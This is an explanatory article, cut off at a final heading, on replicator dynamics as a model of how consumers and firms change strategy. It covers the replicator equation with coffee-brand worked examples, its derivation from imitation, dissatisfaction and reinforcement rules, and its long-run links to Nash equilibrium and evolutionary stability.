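# Replicator dynamics as a model of how firms and consumers change strategy

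## The replicator equation and its origins

Replicator dynamics is a mathematical model of how the mix of behaviours in a large population changes over time. Its central rule, the replicator equation, is that a behaviour becomes more common when it earns more than the population average and rarer when it earns less. Mathematicians wrote the equation in the 1970s to describe contests between animals. Economists have since applied it to firms and consumers, on the view that both often copy what works, or keep doing what has worked for them, without calculating their best option. The individuals in the model are myopic, meaning that they respond to each option's current payoff and don't forecast its future payoff. The main dispute over the model's use in economics is how much leaving out foresight weakens it.

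### Three brands of coffee

In a large population of consumers, suppose each person buys one of three brands of coffee, A, B or C. In game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people do, a strategy is a way of acting that a consumer or firm can adopt, such as buying brand A or following a rule for setting prices. A brand's population share is the fraction of consumers who currently buy it. Its payoff is a numerical measure of what it currently gives a buyer, after allowing for the price and given what everyone else is doing. Other people's choices hardly affect the payoff from coffee, but they matter a great deal for a messaging app, which is useless to someone if nobody else uses it. For a firm, the payoff is usually profit.

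The replicator equation reads:

rate of change of share *i* = share *i* × (payoff *i* − average payoff)

or, in symbols, dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄), where xᵢ is the share of strategy *i*, πᵢ its payoff and π̄ the average payoff. The average weights each payoff by the share of people who receive it. Suppose the brands have shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and payoffs of 5, 4 and 2. The average is then 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6, and the rest follows.

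| Brand | Share now | Payoff | Payoff minus average | Rate of change | Share after a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 5 | +1.4 | +0.28 | 0.228 |
| B | 0.50 | 4 | +0.4 | +0.20 | 0.520 |
| C | 0.30 | 2 | −1.6 | −0.48 | 0.252 |

The last column shows each share after a tenth of a unit of time at its present rate of change. The changes add up to zero, so the shares still add up to one. Only differences in payoff affect the rates of change. Adding ten points to every brand's payoff would raise the average by ten and leave the rates the same.

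Brand B grows because its payoff is above the market average, although every one of its buyers would be better off with A. Weibull (1998), in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?*, notes more generally that strategies' growth rates rank in the same order as their payoffs. If the payoffs stay fixed, the average rises as buyers leave C and passes B's payoff of 4 at about time 0.37. B then has about 54% of the market and begins to shrink. A overtakes it at about time 0.92, when each has roughly 48%.

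If a fourth brand, D, is added with a payoff of 9 but no buyers, its share changes at a rate of 0 × (9 − 3.6), which is zero. A strategy that nobody uses therefore stays unused, however high its payoff. A strategy with some users, in turn, never vanishes completely in finite time, though its share may keep shrinking. The first property limits the equation's use for studying markets, where new products and business methods arrive all the time. Weibull argues that a full evolutionary model needs a separate process to supply variety, which in a market means experiments, innovations and mistakes. The replicator equation covers only the selection among strategies already in use.

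### What best-responding consumers would do

Standard economic theory assumes a more capable consumer, who chooses a best response, the strategy that earns most against what others are doing or what the consumer expects them to do. With the payoffs above, the best response for everybody is brand A. If a tenth of all consumers reconsider during the same short step and each picks the best response, A's share rises to 0.28, while B's falls to 0.45 and C's to 0.27. A gains and C loses under both accounts, but B gains under the replicator equation and loses under best response. Best-responding consumers would also take up brand D as soon as they heard of it.

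The replicator equation is consistent with bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited information, attention or ability to calculate. The consumers in the example do not need to know all the payoffs, or even that A is the best brand.

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a state in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. With fixed payoffs, and leaving D aside, the only equilibrium here has every consumer buying A. This can change when payoffs depend on shares. Suppose A is a café chain that gets crowded, so that its payoff is 6 minus five times its share. The payoff is still 5 at a share of 0.2, but it falls to 4, the same as B's, at a share of 0.4. A population with 40% at A, 60% at B and nobody at C is then a Nash equilibrium, since no customer can do better by moving.

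If all the consumers had instead switched to A at once, because it was the best response to the original shares, each would have received 1, less than C offers. So a best response to the current shares can turn out badly when many people make it together, and avoiding this requires forecasting what the others will do. The replicator equation has a different weakness. If everyone buys B, it predicts no change, although the first person to try the empty café would get almost 6. A rest point is a set of shares that the equation leaves unchanged. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, but this rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, because an unused strategy would give a higher payoff. When every strategy has some users, any rest point is also a Nash equilibrium.

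*From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) applies both replicator and Nash analysis to data from a competitive trading card game. It starts with the observed shares of 14 deck types among players and applies one step of the replicator equation, under which five types should grow and nine should shrink. Grimmsnarl has the highest payoff and gains share, while Dragapult earns less than average and loses share. The Nash analysis identifies the mix of decks that would leave no player with a reason to change. The paper states that the replicator analysis requires similar players, largely unstructured matches, and results that everyone can see, so that all players can copy recent winners. The last condition deserves the closest look for most markets, because card tournaments publish their results but few coffee drinkers know how satisfied other coffee drinkers are.

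### From Nash's thesis to markets

The idea that players could reach equilibrium without calculating it is as old as Nash equilibrium itself. In his doctoral thesis at Princeton, accepted in 1950, Nash gave two interpretations of his concept. In one, rational players reason their way to the solution. In the other, which he called the "mass-action" interpretation, there is a large population for each role in the game, and the individuals who meet are drawn at random. They need not understand the game. They learn from experience how well their various strategies do, and come to use only those that do best. Nash argued that if this happens in every population, the average behaviour is an equilibrium. He published this interpretation nowhere else, and it stayed largely unknown until Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) quoted it at length in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, a seminar held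 in Stockholm when Nash received the Nobel prize in economics.

Nash's passage describes where experience ends up but gives no rule for the path. That rule came from biology, independently of his thesis. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals with dangerous weapons so often fight by harmless conventions. They defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that, once common, earns more than any rare alternative, with earnings measured in reproductive success. In their computer simulation, a "Hawk", which always fights dangerously, averaged −19.5 points against another Hawk, while a "Mouse", which runs away at the first dangerous move, averaged +19.5 against a Hawk. A Mouse therefore does better than a Hawk in a population of Hawks, so Hawk is not evolutionarily stable. The animals do not choose their strategies. Payoffs alone determine which behaviour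 spreads, and they depend on how common each behaviour already is.

Five years later, two mathematicians at Queen's University in Ontario modelled how the shares of strategies change over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, let the number of individuals using each strategy grow at a rate equal to its payoff. In the coffee example, 1,000 consumers would include 200 buyers of A, whose number grows at rate 5 while the whole population grows at the average rate of 3.6. A's share therefore grows at the difference, 1.4, and the replicator equation applies this rule to every strategy. The paper also gives a version for separate generations, in which the new share equals the old one multiplied by (1 + payoff) and divided by (1 + average payoff). One generation takes the three brands to about 0.26, 0.54 and 0.20. Each share moves in the same direction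 as before, but over many generations the jumps can overshoot a state that the smooth version would settle into.

Taylor and Jonker derived the equation from births, but they wrote that strategies may spread either because parents pass them on or because "individuals tend to switch to strategies that are doing well". Economists later took up the second explanation, and imitation is one of several individual behaviors that lead to the same equation. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, Schuster and Sigmund named it the "replicator equation" in 1983.

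Economists took an interest from the late 1980s. Daniel Friedman's *Evolutionary Games in Economics* (1991) was an early statement in a leading journal. Its main example is a used-car market in which buyers either inspect a car or do not, and sellers are either honest or cheat. Buyers and sellers are separate populations, so each strategy's payoff is compared with the average for its own group. With Friedman's payoffs, inspection spreads whenever fewer than half the sellers are honest, and honesty spreads whenever more than half the buyers inspect. If 30% of buyers inspect and 40% of sellers are honest, inspecting has a payoff of 2.4 against 2.2 for not inspecting, so inspection spreads. Honesty has a payoff of 2.7 against 3.1 for cheating, so it declines at first.

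Friedman did not think economists could simply borrow the biologists' equation. Genes give one natural law of growth, but learning and imitation can take many forms. He expected the right dynamic to vary with the setting, so he proved most of his results for a broad family of dynamics that includes the replicator equation. His reservation still stands, though the equation has spread widely. *Evolutionary Games and the Replicator Dynamics* (Mendoza-Palacios and Hernández-Lerma, 2024) lists applications of evolutionary games to industrial organisation, innovation policy, natural resources, corruption and finance, among other fields.

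### Three meanings of "share"

Evolutionary economics, a separate school from evolutionary game theory, draws on Joseph Schumpeter and studies how firms rise, innovate and disappear. Weibull remarked in 1998 that the two fields had so far developed completely independently. Both came to use replicator dynamics, which is one reason the word "share" means different things in work that looks similar.

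In Friedman's used-car market, a share is the fraction of firms (or of buyers) that use a strategy. *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (Metcalfe, 1994) uses competing firms as the population. In that tradition, a share is usually one firm's fraction of total sales, and competitiveness, such as a lower cost or a better product than the average rival's, replaces payoff. In the coffee example, a share is the fraction of consumers who buy a product, and the payoff is what the product is worth to them.

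The fraction of firms using a strategy, a firm's share of sales and its share of consumers can differ and change independently. Suppose two of ten coffee chains undercut their rivals' prices, so the fraction of firms using that strategy is 0.2. One of the two, a large chain, might make 40% of all sales while serving 30% of consumers, because its customers drink more coffee than most. If a third chain takes up undercutting, the fraction of firms using it rises to 0.3, but the large chain's shares of sales and consumers may not change. If the large chain opens more shops, its sales grow although no firm has changed its strategy. An equation for sales can therefore fit a market in which the better firms expand and none changes strategy, so such a fit is not evidence that managers learn or imitate. The payoffs to firms and consumers can also conflict, since a price rise that increases a chain's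 profit on each cup makes the cup a worse buy for the drinker.

Fisher's principle, which Metcalfe borrowed from the geneticist R. A. Fisher, is that the average payoff rises at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs, a measure of how widely they are spread, if firms do not change and their payoffs are fixed. For the three brands the variance is 1.24, so a step of 0.1 raises the average by 0.124, from 3.6 to 3.724. When payoffs depend on shares, the average can fall. Weibull's example is the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Price-cutting among rival firms can have this structure, in which case the price cut spreads through the population under the equation while average profit falls.

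*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives the replicator equation for two kinds of trader as Taylor and Jonker did, from groups that grow in proportion to their payoffs. It lets the size of a group be either the number of traders or the capital behind them. The algebra is the same in both cases, but the markets it describes can differ, since a strategy that most traders follow may account for only a small share of the capital.

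## How simple individual rules produce the equation

Coffee drinkers and coffee chains do not reproduce as animals do, so economists who use the replicator equation need to explain how individual behaviour leads to it. The existing explanations make quite different assumptions about what people do and know, but none requires people to choose a best response to what others are doing.

Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, explains why economists might not want to start by assuming equilibrium. That assumption requires players to fully understand their game and correctly anticipate how others will act, which is a lot to ask when thousands of people take part. He starts instead from a revision protocol, a rule giving the rate at which users of one strategy switch to another. People reconsider only occasionally, at random moments. When they do, the protocol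 gives the chance that they move to each of the other strategies, given the current payoffs and the share of people using each strategy.

Let ρᵢⱼ stand for the rate at which a user of strategy *i* switches to strategy *j*. In a very large population the accidents of individual lives average out, and the shares follow the mean dynamic:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ

The first term is the inflow, which is the share using each strategy *j* times the rate at which its users switch to *i*, summed over all *j*. The second term is the outflow, which is the share using *i* times the rate at which its users leave.

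The mean dynamic is an approximation. According to *Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models*, a textbook chapter on simulating such populations, it works well over finite periods when there are many agents and each revises rarely. The number of agents matters more for firms than for consumers. If 10,000 people each choose at random between two equally likely options, chance typically shifts the split by half a percentage point. With ten firms, the typical shift is about 16 points, so an equation for the fraction of firms using a strategy can be badly wrong in an industry that small.

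### Copying someone who does better

The best-known protocol that leads to the replicator equation is pairwise proportional imitation. When a person's clock rings, she meets someone at random and compares payoffs. If the other person earns more, she switches to that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Otherwise she keeps her current strategy. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024) trace the rule to work by Helbing in 1992 in *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning*.

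1. The chance of meeting a user of strategy *j* is xⱼ, so the switching rate is ρᵢⱼ = xⱼ[πⱼ − πᵢ]₊. The bracket with a plus sign means the difference if it is positive, and zero otherwise.
2. The inflow to strategy *i* is then xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ[πᵢ − πⱼ]₊.
3. The outflow is xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ[πⱼ − πᵢ]₊.
4. One of the two brackets is always zero, so [πᵢ − πⱼ]₊ − [πⱼ − πᵢ]₊ is simply πᵢ − πⱼ. Subtracting the outflow from the inflow leaves dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ).
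5. The shares add up to one and Σⱼ xⱼπⱼ is the average payoff, which gives dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄).

The average payoff appears in the equation, although no one in this population knows it, because each person compares her payoff with that of someone drawn at random. Over many meetings, this amounts to comparing it with the average.

In the coffee market, brands A, B and C have shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and payoffs of 5, 4 and 2. Buyers move from B to A at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.10, from C to A at 0.3 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.18, and from C to B at 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.30. A gains 0.28 and C loses 0.48. B gains 0.30 from C and loses 0.10 to A, a net gain of 0.20. These rates match the earlier table. A second-best brand like B can grow while it gains more customers from worse brands than it loses to better ones.

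So far the buyers compare typical payoffs, 5 for A and 2 for C. A real drinker is more likely to compare the cup she just had with the one somebody else just had. Fontanari (2024) models this kind of comparison in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*. Each individual plays a single game against a random opponent and keeps that one payoff. A randomly chosen individual then looks at another and, if the other's payoff is higher, copies the other's strategy with a probability equal to the difference in payoffs divided by the largest possible difference. Fontanari showed that as the population grows, the shares still follow the replicator equation, apart from a constant that sets the speed.

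The proof depends on the switching probability being a linear function of the payoff difference. Averaging over good and bad luck then leaves the difference between the two average payoffs. A curved function doesn't average out this way, and Fontanari shows that the replicator equation then no longer follows. His example is the Fermi rule, a common S-shaped formula under which people sometimes copy someone who did worse.

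### Dissatisfaction, reinvestment and reinforcement

The equation can also arise when people don't look at anyone else's payoff. In Björnerstedt and Weibull's (1996) *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation*, people become dissatisfied when their payoff falls short of an aspiration level K. Those using strategy *i* leave it at a rate K − πᵢ and copy the first person they meet, whatever that person earns. The outflow from *i* is therefore xᵢ(K − πᵢ). Across the whole population, people leave their strategies at a total rate of K − π̄, and a fraction xᵢ of them switch to *i*, so the inflow is xᵢ(K − π̄). Inflow minus outflow is again xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄).

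With K at 6, buyers of A leave at rate 1, buyers of B at rate 2 and buyers of C at rate 4. A's inflow is 0.48 and its outflow 0.20, which gives the same net change of 0.28 as before. Individual histories differ, however, because some people now leave the best brand for the worst, which never happens under proportional imitation with these payoffs. People also switch between different brands at a total rate of 1.5, against 0.58 under proportional imitation. A researcher therefore couldn't tell the two kinds of consumer apart from market shares alone, but could do so from records of individual purchases. *Passivity Analysis of Replicator Dynamics and its Variations* (Mabrok, 2018) uses a mirror image of the dissatisfaction rule, in which people look only at the other person's payoff and copy that person at a rate that rises with how far the payoff exceeds some floor. This rule also produces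 the replicator equation.

Among firms, the equation can arise without anyone switching strategy. Suppose three coffee chains own 20%, 50% and 30% of an industry's capital, earn yearly profits of 10%, 8% and 4% on it, and reinvest everything. By Taylor and Jonker's argument, applied to capital instead of animals, the first chain's share grows at its own profit rate minus the weighted average, 10 − 7.2 = 2.8% a year, which takes it from 20% to about 20.6%. The argument requires every firm to reinvest the same fraction of its profit. If the most profitable chain pays out its earnings as dividends while a less profitable rival borrows to build, the rival gains share. Checking how closely real firms' growth follows their profits requires company records.

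Reinforcement learning, in the psychologists' sense of repeating what has been rewarding, brings the equation inside one person's head. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, took a theory that Bush and Mosteller had published in the 1950s and applied it to games. The learner chooses each strategy with a certain probability and sees only her own payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, after using strategy *i* and receiving u, she raises its probability pᵢ by u(1 − pᵢ) and cuts the probability of every other strategy by a fraction u. The expected change in pᵢ is

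pᵢuᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − pᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼuⱼ = pᵢ(uᵢ − ū),

where uᵢ is the payoff from *i* and ū is her average payoff. This is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of population shares.

A coffee drinker who buys the three brands with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and whose payoffs are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, will on average have probabilities of 0.228, 0.520 and 0.252 after one cup. These are exactly the shares the coffee market reached after a step of 0.1. Any single cup moves her probabilities much further. If she buys B, its probability jumps from 0.5 to 0.7 and A's falls to 0.12. Börgers and Sarin therefore proved their result for a limit in which the learner adjusts often and by tiny amounts. The working-paper version also gives conditions for the result. Where these fail, people also tend toward probability matching, choosing options roughly in proportion to how often they have paid off.

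This result doesn't automatically carry over to a whole population of learners. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, found that such a population follows a more complicated equation, which describes how the individual probabilities spread out, and that the replicator equation is a special case of it. In an extreme case, 20% of people always buy A, 50% always buy B and 30% always buy C. The market shares are the same as before, but nobody ever changes, because nobody tries a different product. If everyone instead starts with the same probabilities of buying A, B and C and adjusts them in tiny steps, the market follows the replicator equation.

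Mertikopoulos and Sandholm recall that the logit choice rule also leads to the replicator equation. Under this rule, a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so options with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. If a strategy's score is its total payoff since the beginning, the ratio between the probabilities of two strategies grows at a rate equal to the difference in their current payoffs, as it does under the replicator equation.

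### Why copy in proportion?

A rule that leads to a convenient equation may still be a poor one for the person using it. In *Why Imitate, and If So, How?*, Schlag (1998) asked what someone with very little information should do. In his model, people repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs. They know the lowest and highest possible payoffs but not which action is better. After each round, each person sees what one other person did and earned, and forgets everything from earlier rounds. Each person enters the population by replacing a random member and starts with that member's last action.

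Schlag calls a rule "improving" if it never lowers a person's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the payoffs of the actions and whatever everyone else is doing. He proved that a person following an improving rule never switches to an action she hasn't just seen, because that action might be the worst of all while the ones she has seen might be as good as any. The rule must also make the chance of switching from *i* to *j*, minus the chance of switching from *j* to *i* when each action yields the same payoff as in the first case, proportional to *j*'s payoff minus *i*'s.

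Copying anyone who did better does not generally produce the replicator equation, because it can move consumers towards the worse brand. Suppose a safe brand always gives a payoff of 2, while a risky brand gives 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4. Under this rule, a drinker of the safe brand who meets a drinker of the risky one switches 40% of the time, while a drinker of the risky brand who meets a drinker of the safe one switches 60% of the time. Consumers therefore move towards the safe brand, and in a large population it would end up with the whole market. Under proportional imitation, a drinker who meets someone with a higher payoff switches with a probability equal to one tenth of the payoff gap. The safe drinker then switches in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of such meetings and the risky drinker in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. The net movement of 20% is towards the risky brand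 and equals the difference between the average payoffs, 2, divided by the payoff range, 10.

Many improving rules exist, including never switching. Schlag's preferred rule copies a better performer with a probability equal to the payoff gap divided by the range of possible payoffs. No improving rule gives a larger expected gain in any situation. Some rules match its expected gain, including a version of the dissatisfaction rule that ignores the other person's payoff. Among these, Schlag's rule involves the least switching and is the only one under which people never copy someone who did worse. When everyone in a large population uses it, the shares approximately follow a step-by-step version of the replicator equation over any fixed number of rounds.

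Schlag's argument justifies proportional imitation instead of merely assuming it, but the justification depends on his criterion. The guarantee applies to someone who doesn't know whether the action she inherited is good or bad. A person who already uses the best action can only lose by switching, yet she sometimes switches after a bad round. Someone who remembered her last ten rounds could do better, but the model rules out such memory. Each person also acts as if she had just arrived, ignoring how her choice affects later rounds. Schlag extended the result to two populations whose members meet to play a game, where the rule improves a person's payoff against what the other side is currently doing. The justification therefore covers only how to react sensibly to a market that doesn't change for a round.

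### What each rule requires people to know

| Rule | What a person must know | Equation for the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | Her own payoff, and the strategy and payoff of one other person | Replicator |
| Dissatisfaction | Her own payoff, an aspiration level, and the strategy of one other person | Replicator |
| Reinforcement | Her own payoff after each choice | Replicator, if all learners start alike and adjust in small steps |
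| Best response to present play | The present payoff of every strategy, used or unused, accurately enough to rank the top ones | Best-response dynamic |
| Logit choice on present payoffs (noisy best response) | The present payoff of every strategy, though errors in close cases are acceptable | Logit dynamic |
| Logit choice on accumulated payoffs | A running total of what every strategy has paid or would have paid | Replicator |

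Exact best response requires information about every strategy, which is hard to get in a real market, and it makes choices change abruptly. If two brands give payoffs of 5 and 4.99, all best-responding consumers choose the first, and a tiny change in quality or price can move them all to the second. Consumers who imitate others rarely switch when the gap is that small.

However, proportional imitators need to see what others earn, and Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) object in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that they often can't. The dissatisfaction rule avoids this objection, since what other people buy is often visible. Reinforcement also avoids it but needs many repetitions, so it is a plausible account of how people buy coffee but not of how they buy houses. Experiments can test whether people revise their choices in any of these ways.

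None of the six rules involves forecasting. Even the consumer in the table who plays a best response reacts to current payoffs, so people can have more information without having foresight.

### Copying only the top earner

The replicator equation is sensitive to seemingly minor details of the protocol. When payoffs are certain, copying anyone who does better changes only how fast the brands grow or shrink. A would grow by 0.16, B would grow by 0.05 and C would shrink by 0.21, so their growth rates keep the same order. When payoffs are uncertain, the same rule can reverse the direction of change, as in the example of the safe and risky brands.

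Copying only the most successful people makes matters worse. Suppose a safe brand always pays 5, while a risky one pays 10 three times in ten and nothing otherwise, an average of 3. Each brand has half the market. A consumer looks at ten people and copies whoever did best. Each of the ten has a 15% chance of being a lucky buyer of the risky brand, so about 80% of consumers who reconsider see at least one lucky buyer and choose the worse brand. As the risky brand spreads, lucky buyers become easier to find, and the safe brand eventually disappears. Managers who study only the year's most profitable firm run the same risk, because a gamble that paid off looks like good strategy.

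Schlag (1999), in *Which One Should I Imitate?*, found that an imitator who observes two other people should copy the more successful one with the higher probability, but must sometimes copy the other. In a large population, this rule leads to an aggregate monotone dynamic, which ranks strategies and mixtures of strategies by payoff as the replicator equation does, although the shares need not change at the same speed. The ranking therefore still holds when people observe two others instead of one, provided that they use both observations.

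### Comparing mainly with similar options

People rarely compare their choice with a random one from the whole market. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm mention commuters who look at other metro routes before they consider the bus, and computer owners who look first at models from the same maker. They sort strategies into nested groups of similar options. A person whose clock rings compares herself with a member of the whole population with probability λ₀ and with someone in her own group with probability λ₁, or with someone in a still narrower group where there are more levels. She then follows proportional imitation. With two levels, this gives

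dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − λ₀π̄ − λ₁π̄ᵍ),

where π̄ᵍ is the average payoff within the group of strategy *i*. The paper's name for the general equation is the nested replicator dynamics.

In a hypothetical market, one maker sells two laptops, each with a 20% share, with payoffs of 6 and 4. A rival sells one model with a 60% share and a payoff of 2. The market average is 3.2, so under the replicator equation the laptop that pays 4 grows. If owners instead compare within their own maker's range 70% of the time, and across the whole market otherwise, the first maker's average of 5 also matters, and the same laptop's growth rate becomes 4 − 0.3 × 3.2 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.46. The rival's model has a growth rate of −0.36. The better laptop loses share faster in proportion to its size because its owners often compare it with the maker's superior model, while the rival's owners have no other model in their maker's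 range to compare.

So a strategy with a higher payoff no longer always has a higher growth rate, as it does under the replicator equation. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm proved that many long-run properties still hold. Strictly dominated strategies, which earn less than some other strategy whatever everyone else does, still die out, but the speed changes and depends on whether the better strategy is in the same group. If every strategy has some users at the start and the shares settle down, they settle at a Nash equilibrium. Forecasting next year's market shares therefore requires knowing who compares which strategies, but forecasting the eventual outcome may not.

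### Habit and imitation in a consumer market

*A non-standard approach to a market with boundedly rational consumers* (Matzke and Wirth, 2008) combines imitation with habit, and in this model the eventual outcome also changes. Each consumer owns one product or none. Owners of product *i* reconsider at a rate Rᵢ, typically because it has broken, so a durable product has a low Rᵢ. People without any product reconsider at a rate R₀. An owner who reconsiders buys the same product again out of habit with probability sᵢ. Otherwise she buys a different product *j* with probability φⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ reflects how often she comes across it and φⱼ is the chance that it convinces her. If no product convinces her, she goes without one.

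The resulting mean dynamic is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢφᵢR₀(Ψᵢ − xᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Φⱼxⱼ),

with Ψᵢ = 1 − Rᵢ(1 − sᵢ)/(R₀φᵢ) and Φⱼ = 1 − Rⱼ(1 − sⱼ)/R₀. Ecologists know this form as the Lotka–Volterra equation for competing species. Ψᵢ is the share that product *i* would reach if it had the market to itself, and it combines durability, habit and power to convince.

The relation to the replicator equation is easiest to see when every encounter is convincing (φ = 1) and all the rates equal R. Let s̄ be the average habit in the population, counting people who own nothing as zero.

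- Replicator equation, with habit as the payoff: dxᵢ/dt = R xᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)
- Matzke and Wirth: dxᵢ/dt = R xᵢ(sᵢ − s̄ − (1 − sᵢ)xᵢ)

The extra term arises because a consumer who gives up on a product in their model cannot buy it again on the same occasion, even if the next person she meets owns one. If she could, the term would vanish and she would be following the dissatisfaction rule, with K equal to one and habit as the payoff.

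This detail determines whether one product takes the whole market. With habits of 0.8 and 0.7, the first product eventually takes everything under the replicator equation. Under Matzke and Wirth's equation, the two products settle at about 70% and 14%, with 16% of people owning neither. A more popular product has more disappointed owners looking for something else, which keeps the weaker product in the market. Consumers may therefore be imitating each other even when a brand survives beside a better one.

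Matzke and Wirth also separate ownership from sales. Sales per head equal the growth in ownership plus replacements, dxᵢ/dt + Rᵢxᵢ. For a durable product, sales can climb, peak and fall back to the level of replacements while ownership is still rising. A fall in a firm's share of sales does not necessarily mean that consumers are abandoning its product.

They matched the single-product version to the growth of filter cigarette sales in the United States. They assumed that smokers consume 200 packets a year, that non-smokers consider starting 20 times a year, that the chance of being convinced is 0.01 and that habit is 0.9992. With these values, the formula for Ψ gives 20% of the population smoking filter cigarettes in the long run, which they judged reasonable for the 1960s. The simulated curve has the same general shape as the sales curve. But they chose the parameters to match that one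 sales curve, so the agreement is weak evidence about how smokers decided, and other protocols that produce S-shaped growth could fit it too.

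## What the equation predicts for markets in the long run

Proportional imitation, dissatisfaction and small-step reinforcement all lead to the replicator equation, so theorems about its long-run behaviour apply to all three when the population is large. Most of these theorems compare that behaviour with Nash equilibrium, the outcome economists expect from well-informed, calculating players. Imitators often reach it too, but in some markets their mix of strategies circles the equilibrium without reaching it, and small changes in how they revise their strategies can push them further away.

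### Where the shares can settle

Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the equation. In an equilibrium, all the strategies in use earn the same, since otherwise someone could gain by switching. Each therefore earns the average and has a growth rate of zero, while the shares of unused strategies stay at zero.

Not every rest point is a Nash equilibrium. The empty café, for example, is not. A rest point is stable if shares that start near it stay near it, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it. The empty café is neither. If one customer in a thousand tries the café, their payoff is almost 6 while the average is about 4, so the café's share grows about sevenfold in the first unit of time. At any rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, some unused strategy has a higher payoff than the average. Its payoff is still higher when the shares change slightly, so it spreads once it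 has a few users. Every stable rest point is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

Some Nash equilibria are unstable, however. Suppose each of two messaging apps gives a payoff equal to its own share of users. An even split is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody gains by switching. But once 51% use one app, it pays 0.51 against 0.49, and it grows until nearly everyone uses it. Everyone using the same app is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who switched would lose. Strict Nash equilibria are always asymptotically stable, because near one, every other strategy earns less than the average and shrinks. The starting shares decide which app wins. If one app gives twice the payoff per user of the other, it wins only if it starts with more than a third of the population.

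*Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a survey of the mathematics by Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), presents these results as the "folk theorem" of the field. They hold for a finite list of strategies, but firms often choose from a continuous range of prices or quantities. Mendoza-Palacios and Hernández-Lerma establish links between Nash equilibrium and stability for games with a continuous range of strategies, including models of oligopoly, a market with few sellers. However, Hofbauer and Sigmund note that even a strict Nash equilibrium may be unstable in such games.

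### Evolutionarily stable strategies

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, beats any rare alternative, and it may be a mixture of choices. In the café market, where A's payoff is 6 minus five times its share and B's is 4, the stable strategy is to choose A 40% of the time and B the rest of the time.

The theorem is that a population state matching an evolutionarily stable strategy is asymptotically stable. The proof relies on a quantity that keeps rising until the population gets there. Take the product of all the shares, each raised to a power equal to its weight in the stable mixture, which here is x^0.4 × (1 − x)^0.6 if x is the café's share. This product is largest, at about 0.51, when x is 0.4. Its growth rate equals what a customer using the stable mixture would earn at the moment, minus the population's average:

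0.4(6 − 5x) + 0.6 × 4 − [x(6 − 5x) + 4(1 − x)] = 5(0.4 − x)²

The right-hand side is positive at every share except 0.4, so the product rises until the café has 40% of the customers. In other games, evolutionary stability guarantees that the difference is positive near the stable mixture, which is enough for the proof. If the stable mixture includes every strategy, the population reaches it from any starting point where every strategy has some users.

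In this example, each new customer adds to the crowding and makes the café a little worse for the others, so a share that is too high falls and one that is too low rises.

Many games have no evolutionarily stable strategy. The standard example is rock-paper-scissors, in which each strategy beats one rival and loses to the other, as could happen among three sales tactics. Its only Nash equilibrium gives each strategy a third of the population. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe how the shares change when the three strategies are symmetrical. If a win adds more to a strategy's payoff than a loss subtracts, the shares spiral in to equal thirds. If the two amounts are equal, the shares move in closed loops. If a loss subtracts more, the shares spiral outwards until nearly everyone uses one or two strategies at any given time. With four strategies, numerical simulations can produce chaotic paths.

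Economists cannot guarantee convergence to equilibrium by choosing a different myopic rule. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem by Hofbauer and Swinkels covering every rule that responds continuously to payoffs and moves the population towards better replies to its present state. For each such rule, some games have a single Nash equilibrium that the population never approaches from a wide range of starting points.

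### Strictly dominated strategies die out

Viossat (2011) suggests that avoiding strictly dominated strategies may be the most basic idea in the theory of rational play. Under the replicator equation, a population ends up avoiding them even if none of its members knows which strategies are dominated.

The proof compares two shares. If strategy *i* dominates strategy *j*, the average payoff cancels out of the ratio between them:

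d(xⱼ/xᵢ)/dt = (xⱼ/xᵢ)(πⱼ − πᵢ)

The last bracket is always negative, so the ratio shrinks towards zero. Among the three coffee brands with fixed payoffs, C's payoff is 3 lower than A's. C starts with one and a half times as many buyers as A, but it has 7.5% as many after one unit of time and 0.4% after two. If C's payoff were only 0.01 lower than A's, the ratio would fall much more slowly, taking about 230 units of time to reach a tenth of its starting value.

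Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, trace this result to a 1980 proof by Akin. The same argument, with a weighted product of shares in place of xᵢ, shows that the equation also eliminates a strategy dominated by a mixture of others. Both results require the dominating strategies to have some users at the start.

### Quality and inspection

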